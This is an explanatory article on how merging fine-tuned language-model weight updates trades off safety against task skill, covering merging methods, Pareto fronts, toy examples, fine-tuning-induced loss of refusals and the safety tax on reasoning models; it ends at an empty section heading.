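# Safety and utility trade-offs when model weight updates are merged

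## Merged weight updates and what a trade-off curve shows

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into one network, usually without further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns input text into output. Developers merge models to reuse work. For example, a company that has trained one chat model to refuse harmful requests and another, built from the same original, on medical texts might want a single model with both properties.

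The merged model often does worse than one of its parents. It may answer harmful requests that the chat model refused, or it may lose some of the medical skill. The developer can shift the balance by giving one parent a larger share in the mixture. A plot of safety against medical skill for many such mixtures often slopes downwards, meaning that mixtures with higher scores on one measure have lower scores on the other. The slope may mean that safe behaviour and medical skill require different values for the same weights. It may also come from the way people merge, train and test the models.

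### Fine-tuning and weight updates

A developer usually makes a specialist model by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The total change is small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning typically changes each weight by no more than 0.002.

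The weight update of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the weights of the model it started from. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on task i, the update is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* under the name "task vector", which many papers still use.

A full update takes as much storage as the model itself. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by restricting the form of the update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. The layer then computes with W₀ + BA. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size they cite for the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 in total. After training, the developer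 can multiply B by A and add the result to W₀, which leaves a model with an ordinary weight update. LoRA updates therefore merge by the same rule as full ones if the developer adds the products BA. Adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately before multiplying would create cross terms that neither fine-tuning run produced.

Most merging starts from one formula:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

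Each λ is a merge coefficient, which multiplies an update before it is added to the sum. With a single update, a coefficient of 1 gives the fine-tuned model and a coefficient of 0 gives the starting model. The formula assumes that all the parents come from the same starting model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two networks trained separately from scratch may keep the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning from a common starting model keeps the hidden units in the same order.

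A safety vector is a weight update meant to make a model behave safely. One way to obtain it is to subtract a less safe model's weights from a safer one's. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method for repairing customers' fine-tuned models. The provider trains a copy of its model on harmful data to make it unsafe, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds the difference, multiplied by a coefficient, to the customer's model. Ilharco and colleagues had tried an early form of this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting update from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

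### The standard merging methods

Averaging takes the mean of corresponding weights across the models. For n models trained from the same starting weights, this equals the merge formula with every coefficient set to 1/n, so each update is applied at 1/n of its trained strength.

Task arithmetic adds the updates with coefficients that the developer chooses, usually by trying several values on held-out examples. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two image-classification updates kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate specialist models, and that adding all eight kept 91.2%. Their updates were nearly at right angles to one another in weight space, and Song and Zheng expect addition to cause little interference in that case.

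SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, blends two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. If two vectors are equally long but point in different directions, the midpoint of the straight line between them is shorter than either, and the arc avoids that shrinkage. If Ω is the angle between the weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, the blend at position t is [sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·θ₁ + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·θ₂.

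*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses interference between updates in three steps. It first sets all but the largest entries in each update to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change across the updates, and averages only the changes with that sign.

Yu and colleagues' method, DARE, randomly drops a share p of an update's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps each layer's expected output the same. The thinned updates are then merged with another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of skill, but the method failed on models whose weights had moved much further during continued pre-training.

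The newer methods do not reliably beat the older ones. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the starting model, generally by less than 1% on average. TIES stayed close to the starting model's scores. The researchers' settings may partly explain this, since they kept only a tenth of each update and then multiplied the averaged result by 0.1.

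In *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues report an experiment similar to the medical example above, in which they used four methods to merge Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2. The models merged by averaging and by SLERP beat both parents on all six benchmarks, three medical and three general. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the averaged model scored 39.1%, compared with 38.4% for the medical parent and 35.9% for the chat parent. None of the benchmarks tested refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how merging affected the chat model's safety training.

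### Scores for safety and utility

Evaluators measure safety by sending the model harmful requests and having a judge, usually another language model, grade each reply. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that get a harmful reply. In *DataShield* (2026), for example, the judge grades each reply from 1 to 5, and grades 4 and 5 count as successful attacks. Li and colleagues instead report the share of replies that the judge deems safe. A static test sends every model the same prompts, while an adaptive test tailors them to the model being tested, as a determined attacker would.

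Utility scores take more varied forms. For mathematics or medical exams, they are the percentage of correct answers. For open-ended tasks, a judge compares the model's reply with that of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's reply. Merging studies often divide each score by that of the specialist parent, so 1.0 means the merged model fully retains the skill. *CoMerge* (2026) reports scores on this scale for two merges of the same five specialists, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TIES retained more of the safety score than averaging did (0.979 against 0.944) but slightly less of the mathematics score (0.958 against 0.968).

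A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Evaluators therefore often measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts that only sound dangerous. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) shows how the two scores move together. Its method does not change the weights. It mixes in a safer model's predictions while the main model generates text, and one setting controls the strength of the mixture. As the strength increased from 0.10 to 0.50, refusal of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%. Over-refusal reached 24.4% on the XSTest prompts but stayed below 21% throughout on OR-Bench-Hard.

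The judge that scores safety can make systematic errors. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and replied to harmful requests with a single meaningless character, which the judge Llama Guard often marked as unsafe. The safety and utility scores plotted together may also come from different models. In part of their study, Li and colleagues applied the same safety update to models fine-tuned by a malicious customer and models fine-tuned by an honest one, then measured safety on the first group and accuracy on the second.

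### Domination, the front and the curve

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, define these terms using losses and distinguish two cases. If a single setting of the weights is best for every task, the front is a single point. Otherwise the tasks compete, and the front is a curve along which one task can improve only if another gets worse. They consider competition more common in practice.

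The results in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) illustrate the definition. The team fine-tuned Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, separately on general data, safety data and a mixture of the two. They then merged the general model with the safety model by four methods and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives their results for models trained on preference pairs, each of which has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Both scores are relative to the original Aya 23, and higher is better.

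| Model | Cut in harmful outputs | Win rate on general prompts | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% | all others except TIES |
| Mixture, 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% | safety only, SLERP, DARE-TIES |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% | none |
| Averaging merge | 48.6% | 75.0% | safety only, SLERP, DARE-TIES |
| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% | none |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% | safety only |
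| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% | none |

Comparing only TIES and SLERP overstates how much general performance is lost for added safety. TIES is seven points ahead on safety and fourteen points behind on general performance, but the model trained on safety data alone is safer than TIES and only three points behind SLERP on general performance. The trade-off also depended on the kind of training. When Aakanksha and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same three data sets, more safety data made the models safer but lowered their general performance. As the share of safety data grew, the reduction in harmful outputs rose from 41.4% to 56.6% to 64.4%, while the win rate fell from 70.0% to 67.4% to 64.8%. With preference pairs, the safety-only model led the other two on both scores. Small gaps in the table are unreliable, however. The win rates are based on 200 prompts in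 six languages, which gives a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the order of SLERP and DARE-TIES on that score is uncertain.

A merged model's scores depend on every coefficient and on other settings, such as the share of entries that TIES keeps. The trade-off surface gives safety and utility as functions of all these settings. A trade-off curve shows only the scores that one method produces as one setting varies. Aakanksha and colleagues drew such a curve by raising the safety model's share in an average, and found that harmful outputs fell while general performance declined. Their curve is one path across the surface, which covers only the models that merging those particular updates can produce. The Pareto front is the limit over all attainable models, so a method's curve can lie well inside it, among scores that better models dominate.

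Several experiments have found such gaps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, point out that a search over coefficients can reach only the span of the updates, meaning the weights you can get by adding some multiple of each update to the starting weights. They continued training merged image classifiers on a small held-out set covering nine tasks, and average accuracy rose by 9 to 20 percentage points. Almost all the change in the weights was outside the span, and applying only the part inside it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Training also beat the best coefficients they could find for their language models. None of their tasks tested safety, and further training on labelled examples goes beyond merging in the usual sense, but the result shows that even a thorough coefficient search can miss large improvements.

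The choice of safety vector can matter just as much. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three practical tasks, each with harmful examples mixed in. Afterwards, only 11% to 20% of its replies to harmful requests were safe. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the difference between the original model and an unsafe copy, brought the figure to between 13% and 21%. Li and colleagues then added their own safety update, which they had trained to work on many damaged versions of the model while preserving task performance. Safe replies rose to at least 98%, and accuracy on the three tasks stayed within about one point of the unrepaired models.

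The fine-tuning data can also move a curve. *VC-Soup* (2026) kept the merging procedure fixed and varied how consistent the training examples were in the values they expressed. With more consistent data, the curve of helpfulness against harmlessness moved outwards and became flatter, so a gain in harmlessness came with a smaller loss of helpfulness.

Other gaps are harder to interpret. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), merged models did not reach the high reward of a model trained directly with a 90% emphasis on reward. This shows that the merged curve has a limited range, but it does not show that the directly trained model dominates the merged ones, because higher reward generally came with worse harmlessness in that experiment.

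A single model that dominates part of a trade-off curve proves that this part is not on the Pareto front. Failing to find such a model is much weaker evidence that it is, because untried coefficients, other updates, or weights outside the span of the updates might still produce one.

### An example with two weights

Different causes can produce the same curve, as a model small enough to solve by hand shows. Suppose the model has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. Its safety loss is ½(x − 1)² and its domain loss is ½(y − 1)², so both losses start at 0.5. Safety training moves x to 1, so the safety update is (1, 0).

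In Case 1 the domain update is (0, 1), and the two updates change different weights. Averaging them gives the model (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.125 on each objective. If the developer varies the shares, giving a to the safety update and 1 − a to the domain update, the merged model is (a, 1 − a) and the losses are ½(1 − a)² and ½a². These satisfy

√(2 · safety loss) + √(2 · domain loss) = 1,

a smooth curve on which every gain in safety costs some domain skill. The trade-off is false. Adding the updates at full strength gives (1, 1), where both losses are zero. The curve exists only because averaging forces the shares to sum to one. SLERP softens the problem, with a loss of about 0.043 on each objective at its midpoint, because the arc shrinks the updates less.

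Something like Case 1 happens in practice. Yadav and colleagues compared averaging updates with adding them at a fixed coefficient of 0.4. On the language model T5-large, the average score was 59.6 for averaging and 73.5 for adding. But on one of their two image models, averaging did better, scoring 65.8 compared with 60.4 for adding.

In Case 2 the loss functions stay the same, but the domain update is (−1, 1). Fine-tuning has moved x to −1 even though the domain loss does not depend on x. Adding the updates gives (0, 1), with a domain loss of zero and a safety loss of 0.5, so the drift in x has exactly cancelled the safety training. Removing the drift from the domain update before adding gives (1, 1) and zero loss on both. Doubling the safety coefficient also works, since 2 · (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1).

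A developer who did neither could easily mistake the drift for a conflict. With the safety coefficient held at 1 and the domain coefficient d varied, the merged model is (1 − d, d), and its losses trace the same curve as averaging did in Case 1. A shared coefficient c does no better, because the merged model is then (0, c) and the safety loss stays at 0.5 whatever the value of c. Yang and colleagues note that most studies which merge many updates search over a single shared coefficient, because trying every combination takes too much computation.

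Similar drift occurs in real models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text in various languages changed how often models complied with harmful requests. For the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, the compliance rate often doubled, and it rose drastically with every language except Irish.

Removing drift requires a way to identify it. Yadav and colleagues found that the largest 20% of an update's entries preserve nearly all of the skill, so the rest could be discarded with little loss of skill. In Case 2, however, the drift is as large as the useful change, so trimming by size cannot separate the two. DARE drops entries at random, which preserves the drift on average along with everything else. Safety-aware merging methods are designed to identify the harmful part in other ways, such as by comparing the domain update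 with a safety vector.

Case 3 changes the domain loss itself, to ½(x + 1)². Safety now needs x = 1 and the domain needs x = −1, so no weights satisfy both. For any x between −1 and 1, the square root of twice the safety loss is 1 − x and the square root of twice the domain loss is 1 + x. The front therefore obeys

√(2 · safety loss) + √(2 · domain loss) = 2.

Every x outside that range is worse on both losses than the nearer end of the range. If the domain update is (−1, 0), both averaging and adding return the model to its starting point, with a loss of 0.5 on each objective. The model (1, 1) dominates those scores in Case 1, but in Case 3 they are on the front. The next table gives the safety loss and then the domain loss for each merge.

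| | Average | Add | Add with safety doubled | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: separate weights | 0.125, 0.125 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Case 2: needless drift | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Case 3: opposed losses | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 2 | any point on the front |

Doubling the safety coefficient repairs the model in Case 2, overshoots in Case 1 and destroys the domain skill in Case 3. A developer who sees only the scores of a few merges cannot tell from the downward slope which case applies.

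Two losses have a gradient conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative at the current weights, so a small gradient step that reduces one loss raises the other. In Case 3 this holds everywhere between x = −1 and x = 1. In Cases 1 and 2 the losses depend on different weights, so the inner product is always zero, even where the merged model has lost its safety training. Case 3 is also the only case in which the trade-off remains whatever method is used. Training on a fixed weighted sum of the two losses (scalarization) or removing the opposing part of a gradient (gradient surgery) could at best reach a different point on the same front in Case 3.

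Only Case 3 is a real conflict, and people disagree about how closely merged language models resemble it. One view is that safe behaviour and domain competence place conflicting requirements on the same weights, so the best trade-off curves approach a front that no merging method can pass. The other is that weights good at both exist and can be reached, and that the apparent conflict comes from the merging method, the fine-tuning or the tests.

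## The case that safety and competence conflict in the weights

Some researchers suspect a real conflict in language models, like the one in Case 3. They cite prompts on which the safe and competent answers differ, the shape of the loss around a safety-trained model, and reasoning models that got worse at mathematics and science after safety training.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Some requests are dual-use, meaning the same information can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full but refused a more malicious-sounding request for the same information.

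Suppose the safety data contain only refusals of such a prompt, while the domain data contain only full answers. If the model refuses with probability p and otherwise answers in full, its safety loss on the prompt is −ln p and its domain loss is −ln(1 − p). These satisfy

e^(−safety loss) + e^(−domain loss) = 1.

At p = ½ both losses are about 0.69, and lowering one raises the other. The weights affect the two losses only through p, so this curve is the Pareto front for the prompt, regardless of the model's size or how the developer trains or merges it.

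Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on the damage for two ways of fine-tuning a safety-trained model. The first mixes safety data into the training. Developers often have no access to the data that originally made the model safe, so they use a substitute and minimise

domain loss + w · loss on the substitute safety data,

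where w sets the emphasis on safety. Chen and colleagues define the safety gap as the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss, and the capability gap as the same difference on the domain data. They prove that the safety gap is at most a sum of several terms. One is proportional to 1/w, and the others shrink as the substitute data become more similar to the original, in both prompts and answers. For the capability gap they prove

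capability gap ≤ w · Σ q(x) · KL(s(x) ‖ d(x)).

The sum runs over the context overlap, Chen and colleagues' term for the prompts x that occur in both the substitute safety data and the domain data. The share of the safety data with prompt x is q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the distribution of the safety data's answers, s(x), differs from that of the domain data's answers, d(x), and is zero when the two are the same.

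Both results are upper bounds, so they limit how bad the damage can be but don't prove that any damage must occur. If the two data sets have no prompts in common, the sum is empty and the capability gap is zero.

The theorem assumes that the log-probability of any answer stays within a fixed limit and that the model can reproduce each target answer distribution. The proof of the capability bound requires a stronger assumption, because it compares the trained model with one that gives the domain answer to every domain prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. A single setting of the weights must be able to do both. The theorem therefore allows for a conflict over shared prompts, but assumes that the weights can fit the right answers to all other prompts at once.

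The second strategy uses no safety data and keeps the fine-tuned weights within a distance r of the safety-trained model. Chen and colleagues assume that, within this distance, the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of movement, so the safety gap grows by at most L · r. L is large where the safety loss landscape is steep. They also show that fine-tuning reduces the capability gap by at least G²/(2M), where G is the length of the domain gradient at the safety-trained model and M limits how fast that gradient changes. The proof takes a step of length G/M, so it works only if r is at least that large. It does not estimate how much capability would be lost with a smaller r.

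Of these results, only the limit L · r applies directly to merging, because it depends on the final weights and not on how they were reached. Adding a domain update with coefficient c to a safety-trained model moves the weights by c times the update's length. If this distance is less than r, the safety loss rises by at most L times the distance. This result limits how much merging can harm safety, so it does not prove that safety and competence conflict.

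When Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, the safety gap shrank and the capability gap grew as w rose from 0.1 to 0.9, as predicted. Fine-tuning on code changes, which have little in common with the safety prompts, gave the smallest capability gap. But the "safety" data were Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the experiment scored the model by its loss on them. It therefore measured the decline in general instruction-following rather than how often the model refused harmful requests.

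The obvious objection to the dual-use argument is that a model can give a partial answer instead of refusing or answering in full. Yuan and colleagues trained models to help as much as the safety policy allows, using a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety. Asked about the ignition circuit, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A controlled comparison used two models that differed only in whether their safety training used this reward or taught them to either answer or refuse. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the model trained with this reward was safer on dual-use requests, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful. The helpfulness averages come from different sets of replies, because they cover only each model's safe replies, but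 the answer-or-refuse model was still not on the Pareto front.

Partial answers are hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. It scored each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe replies zero. On the ambiguous versions, the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.63, and the average across models was 0.48. Replies that discussed the risky topic only in general terms were often still unsafe, while replies that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. When a model stayed safe on both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task, its score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. Most of the loss therefore came from unsafe replies rather than from help that a safe model had to withhold.

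A licensed technician may need exactly the numbers that GPT-5 withheld, and the model cannot check who is asking, so some conflict between safety and competence seems to remain for such requests. This conflict comes from the request itself, so a model trained from scratch faces it as much as a merged one does. It can explain a merging curve only if the safety and utility tests contain such requests. Medical licensing questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so this conflict is a poor explanation for a merged model's loss of accuracy on them.

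### Curvature and the drift towards unsafe weights

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals even when the text has nothing to do with harmful requests, as in the multilingual experiments above. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on the weights themselves. They start from the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. If F comes from safe replies and the weights move by a small amount Δ from the safety-trained model, the safety loss rises by about

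½ ΔᵀFΔ.

Moving the weights along an eigenvector of F reduces safety more the larger its eigenvalue is, with almost no loss when the eigenvalue is small. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors span a safety subspace.

A random update would nearly always miss such a subspace. With 100 sensitive directions in a model of 3 billion weights, the expected share of the update's squared length inside the subspace is one part in 30 million. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning ends up there anyway, because the path of training bends. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

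1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient of the fine-tuning loss starts almost at right angles to those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: the gradient changes along the path in such a way that it turns towards them. The strength of this turn is γ.

If g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H is the matrix of its rates of change, the weights after a short training time t have moved by

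−t·g + ½t²·Hg + smaller terms.

Because of the second part of the condition, the first term has almost no component in the safety subspace. Because of the third part, the t² term does have a component there, called the quadratic drift. Its size, weighted by the curvature of the safety loss, is at least ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of this weighted drift, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

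An example with two weights shows the mechanism and a limit of the argument. Let the safety loss be ½x² and the domain loss ½(1 − y(1 − x))², and start from a safety-trained model at (0, 0). The domain gradient at that point is (0, −1), which is at right angles to the x-axis, so training raises y first. Once y is above zero, lowering x also reduces the domain loss, so x starts to fall. Early on, y is about t, x is about −½t² and the safety loss is about t⁴/8, as the theory predicts. If training continues until the domain loss is zero, it stops at about (−0.27, 0.79) with a safety loss of 0.037.

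Yet the model (0, 1) has zero loss on both objectives, so they don't conflict even though all three parts of the condition hold. Curvature can explain why ordinary training damages safety, but it doesn't show that the domain skill requires the damage. The example belongs with the needless drift of Case 2, even though the drift here helps reduce the domain loss during training.

The general proof is also weaker than the example suggests. The error in the approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. Springer and colleagues subtract this error and still conclude that the loss grows as t⁴, but that does not follow for early training without a further assumption. The safety subspace also rotates as the weights change, so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in any model because doing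 so required too much computation, so their experiments do not test the third part of the condition.

They tested the other ideas on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated F from gradients on 100 safe replies. Its eigenvalues fell steeply, as the first part of the condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so only the steep fall among those 100 is informative.

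They then fine-tuned both models on seven data sets and gave each finished update an overlap score, which is ΔᵀFΔ computed on a compressed version of the weights. A judge graded the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average grades for full fine-tuning and for LoRA.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
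|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions picked to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
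| Harmful questions and answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice data sets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful one, while the three benign data sets scored much lower. The instructions picked to weaken safety, however, did not score noticeably higher than the benign sets. The maths problems also fit the theory poorly, because they are a benign set with low overlap but made Qwen3 almost as harmful as the bad advice did.

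Fine-tuning often makes models more harmful, but not always. Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning did so in their tests, though their figures for LLaMA with LoRA include two exceptions. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and on maths problems each left the harmfulness grade at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

For LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm in either model. This matters because many of the updates people merge are LoRA updates. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature effect, which the score leaves out. That is hard to accept, because the score uses the finished update, which already contains any drift that curvature caused. Their other suggestion, that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F misses, seems more plausible. The updates may also have been too large for the approximation.

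### Applying the argument to finished updates

The fourth-power law describes a training run, and a merge has no training time. If τ is a finished domain update and a is its merge coefficient, adding aτ to the safety-trained model raises the safety loss by about

½a² · τᵀFτ,

as long as aτ is small. The loss grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling a multiplies it by four. The orthogonality in the second part of the condition is no protection by then, since τ includes whatever drift built up later. In many merges, the domain update also comes from a training run that started at the original model and not at the safety-trained one, so the condition would describe a path that nobody took. What counts is how much of τ lies in the safety subspace of the model that receives it.

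In the two-weight example, adding half of the finished update gives a safety loss of 0.009, while an earlier checkpoint of the same training run with the same domain loss would have a safety loss of 0.003. The earlier checkpoint does better because the drift comes mostly late in training, and scaling down the finished update shrinks the drift only by the same factor as everything else in the update. If real models behave the same way, a curve drawn by varying the coefficient of a finished update makes the trade-off look worse than it is, and merging an earlier checkpoint would do better.

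Merging also allows a repair. Deleting the change in x leaves the model at (0, 0.79), with no safety loss and a domain loss of 0.023. Raising the coefficient to 1.27 then brings it to (0, 1), where both losses are zero. The same operation would fail in a language model if its safety subspace also carried general skills, and the curvature argument does not address whether it does.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

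Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety training affects these models' reasoning. Other researchers had made its main model, s1.1-32B, by training a Qwen chat model with 32 billion weights on worked solutions. That training had raised the average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

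Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two data sets. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning about each harmful request. DirectRefusal, which they built, answers each request with the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score by 7.09 points, to 56.3%, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91 points, to 32.5%. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax and describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable.

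The loss of accuracy varied fourfold with the training data, but this does not prove that a bad recipe caused it, because the two models ended up at different levels of safety. After SafeChain, 30.8% of the answers were still harmful, compared with 0.8% after DirectRefusal. Neither model was better on both safety and accuracy, so both could lie on a single trade-off curve, along which the first half of the safety improvement reduces accuracy only slightly and the second half reduces it much more. The size of the smaller loss is also uncertain. Nearly half of the 7.09 points comes from AIME24, a contest with 30 problems, on which the model solved three fewer than before.

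Other results in the same study fit less well with the idea that making a model safer requires a fixed loss of competence. SafeChain lowered the science score of a second reasoning model, LIMO32B, by eight points, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the score by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues conjectured that data close to a model's own style do less damage.

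Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having each model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The table shows their results with DirectRefusal. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the model. The two models' reasoning averages use slightly different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within each model.

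| Model | Safety training | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| s1.1-7B | Original examples | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | Rewritten examples | 48.7% | 1.9% |
| s1.1-7B | Rewritten examples, QLoRA | 59.2% | 4.7% |
| s1.1-32B | None | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Original examples | 47.0% | 0.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Rewritten examples | 60.1% | 2.7% |

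These models are similarly safe, which makes the comparison much fairer. On the smaller model, rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 lost points, while harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point. With QLoRA, the reasoning average ended slightly above where it had started, and the model gave safe replies to 98.7% of the prompts in three further safety tests. It is unclear how much of this result comes from the rewriting, because QLoRA training on the original examples left both safety and reasoning almost unchanged. Either way, the resulting model is safe and has kept its reasoning ability, so most of the loss under the original recipe was not necessary for safety.

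Other work supports this reading. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that refusal training with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did while keeping their reasoning close to the original, and that rank-1 updates were enough. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety examples. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on both objectives together caused no loss of reasoning.

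Some evidence still supports a real conflict. On s1.1-32B, the rewritten examples left a loss of 8.3 points, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies also reduced the safety tax without removing it. The safety scores may also make the repaired models look better than they are. s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest before safety training, but half of them after training on the original DirectRefusal examples. A third data set, R1-ACT, which teaches the model to assess each request before deciding, lowered over-refusal to 19%, but full fine-tuning on it cut the reasoning average to 21.1%. A convincing demonstration that the tax is avoidable would have to keep both over-refusal and harmful answers low.

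Part of the link between reasoning and harmful answers does not involve a change in the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the same harmful requests with step-by-step thinking turned on and off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights, although the increase in the largest model was small. The weights were identical in both modes, so anyone who compares a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model will attribute to the weight update some harm that comes from thinking step by step.

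For merging, the most useful lesson of these experiments is that a safety vector can carry damage to reasoning along with refusals. If a developer subtracted the weights of s1.1-32B from those of the copy trained on DirectRefusal, the difference would include whatever made the copy reason worse than the Qwen chat model that s1.1-32B came from, perhaps a habit of cutting its thinking short. Adding this vector to another reasoning model with increasing coefficients would probably produce a steep trade-off curve, largely because of the choice of those 1,000 examples.

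## The case that the merging method creates the conflict

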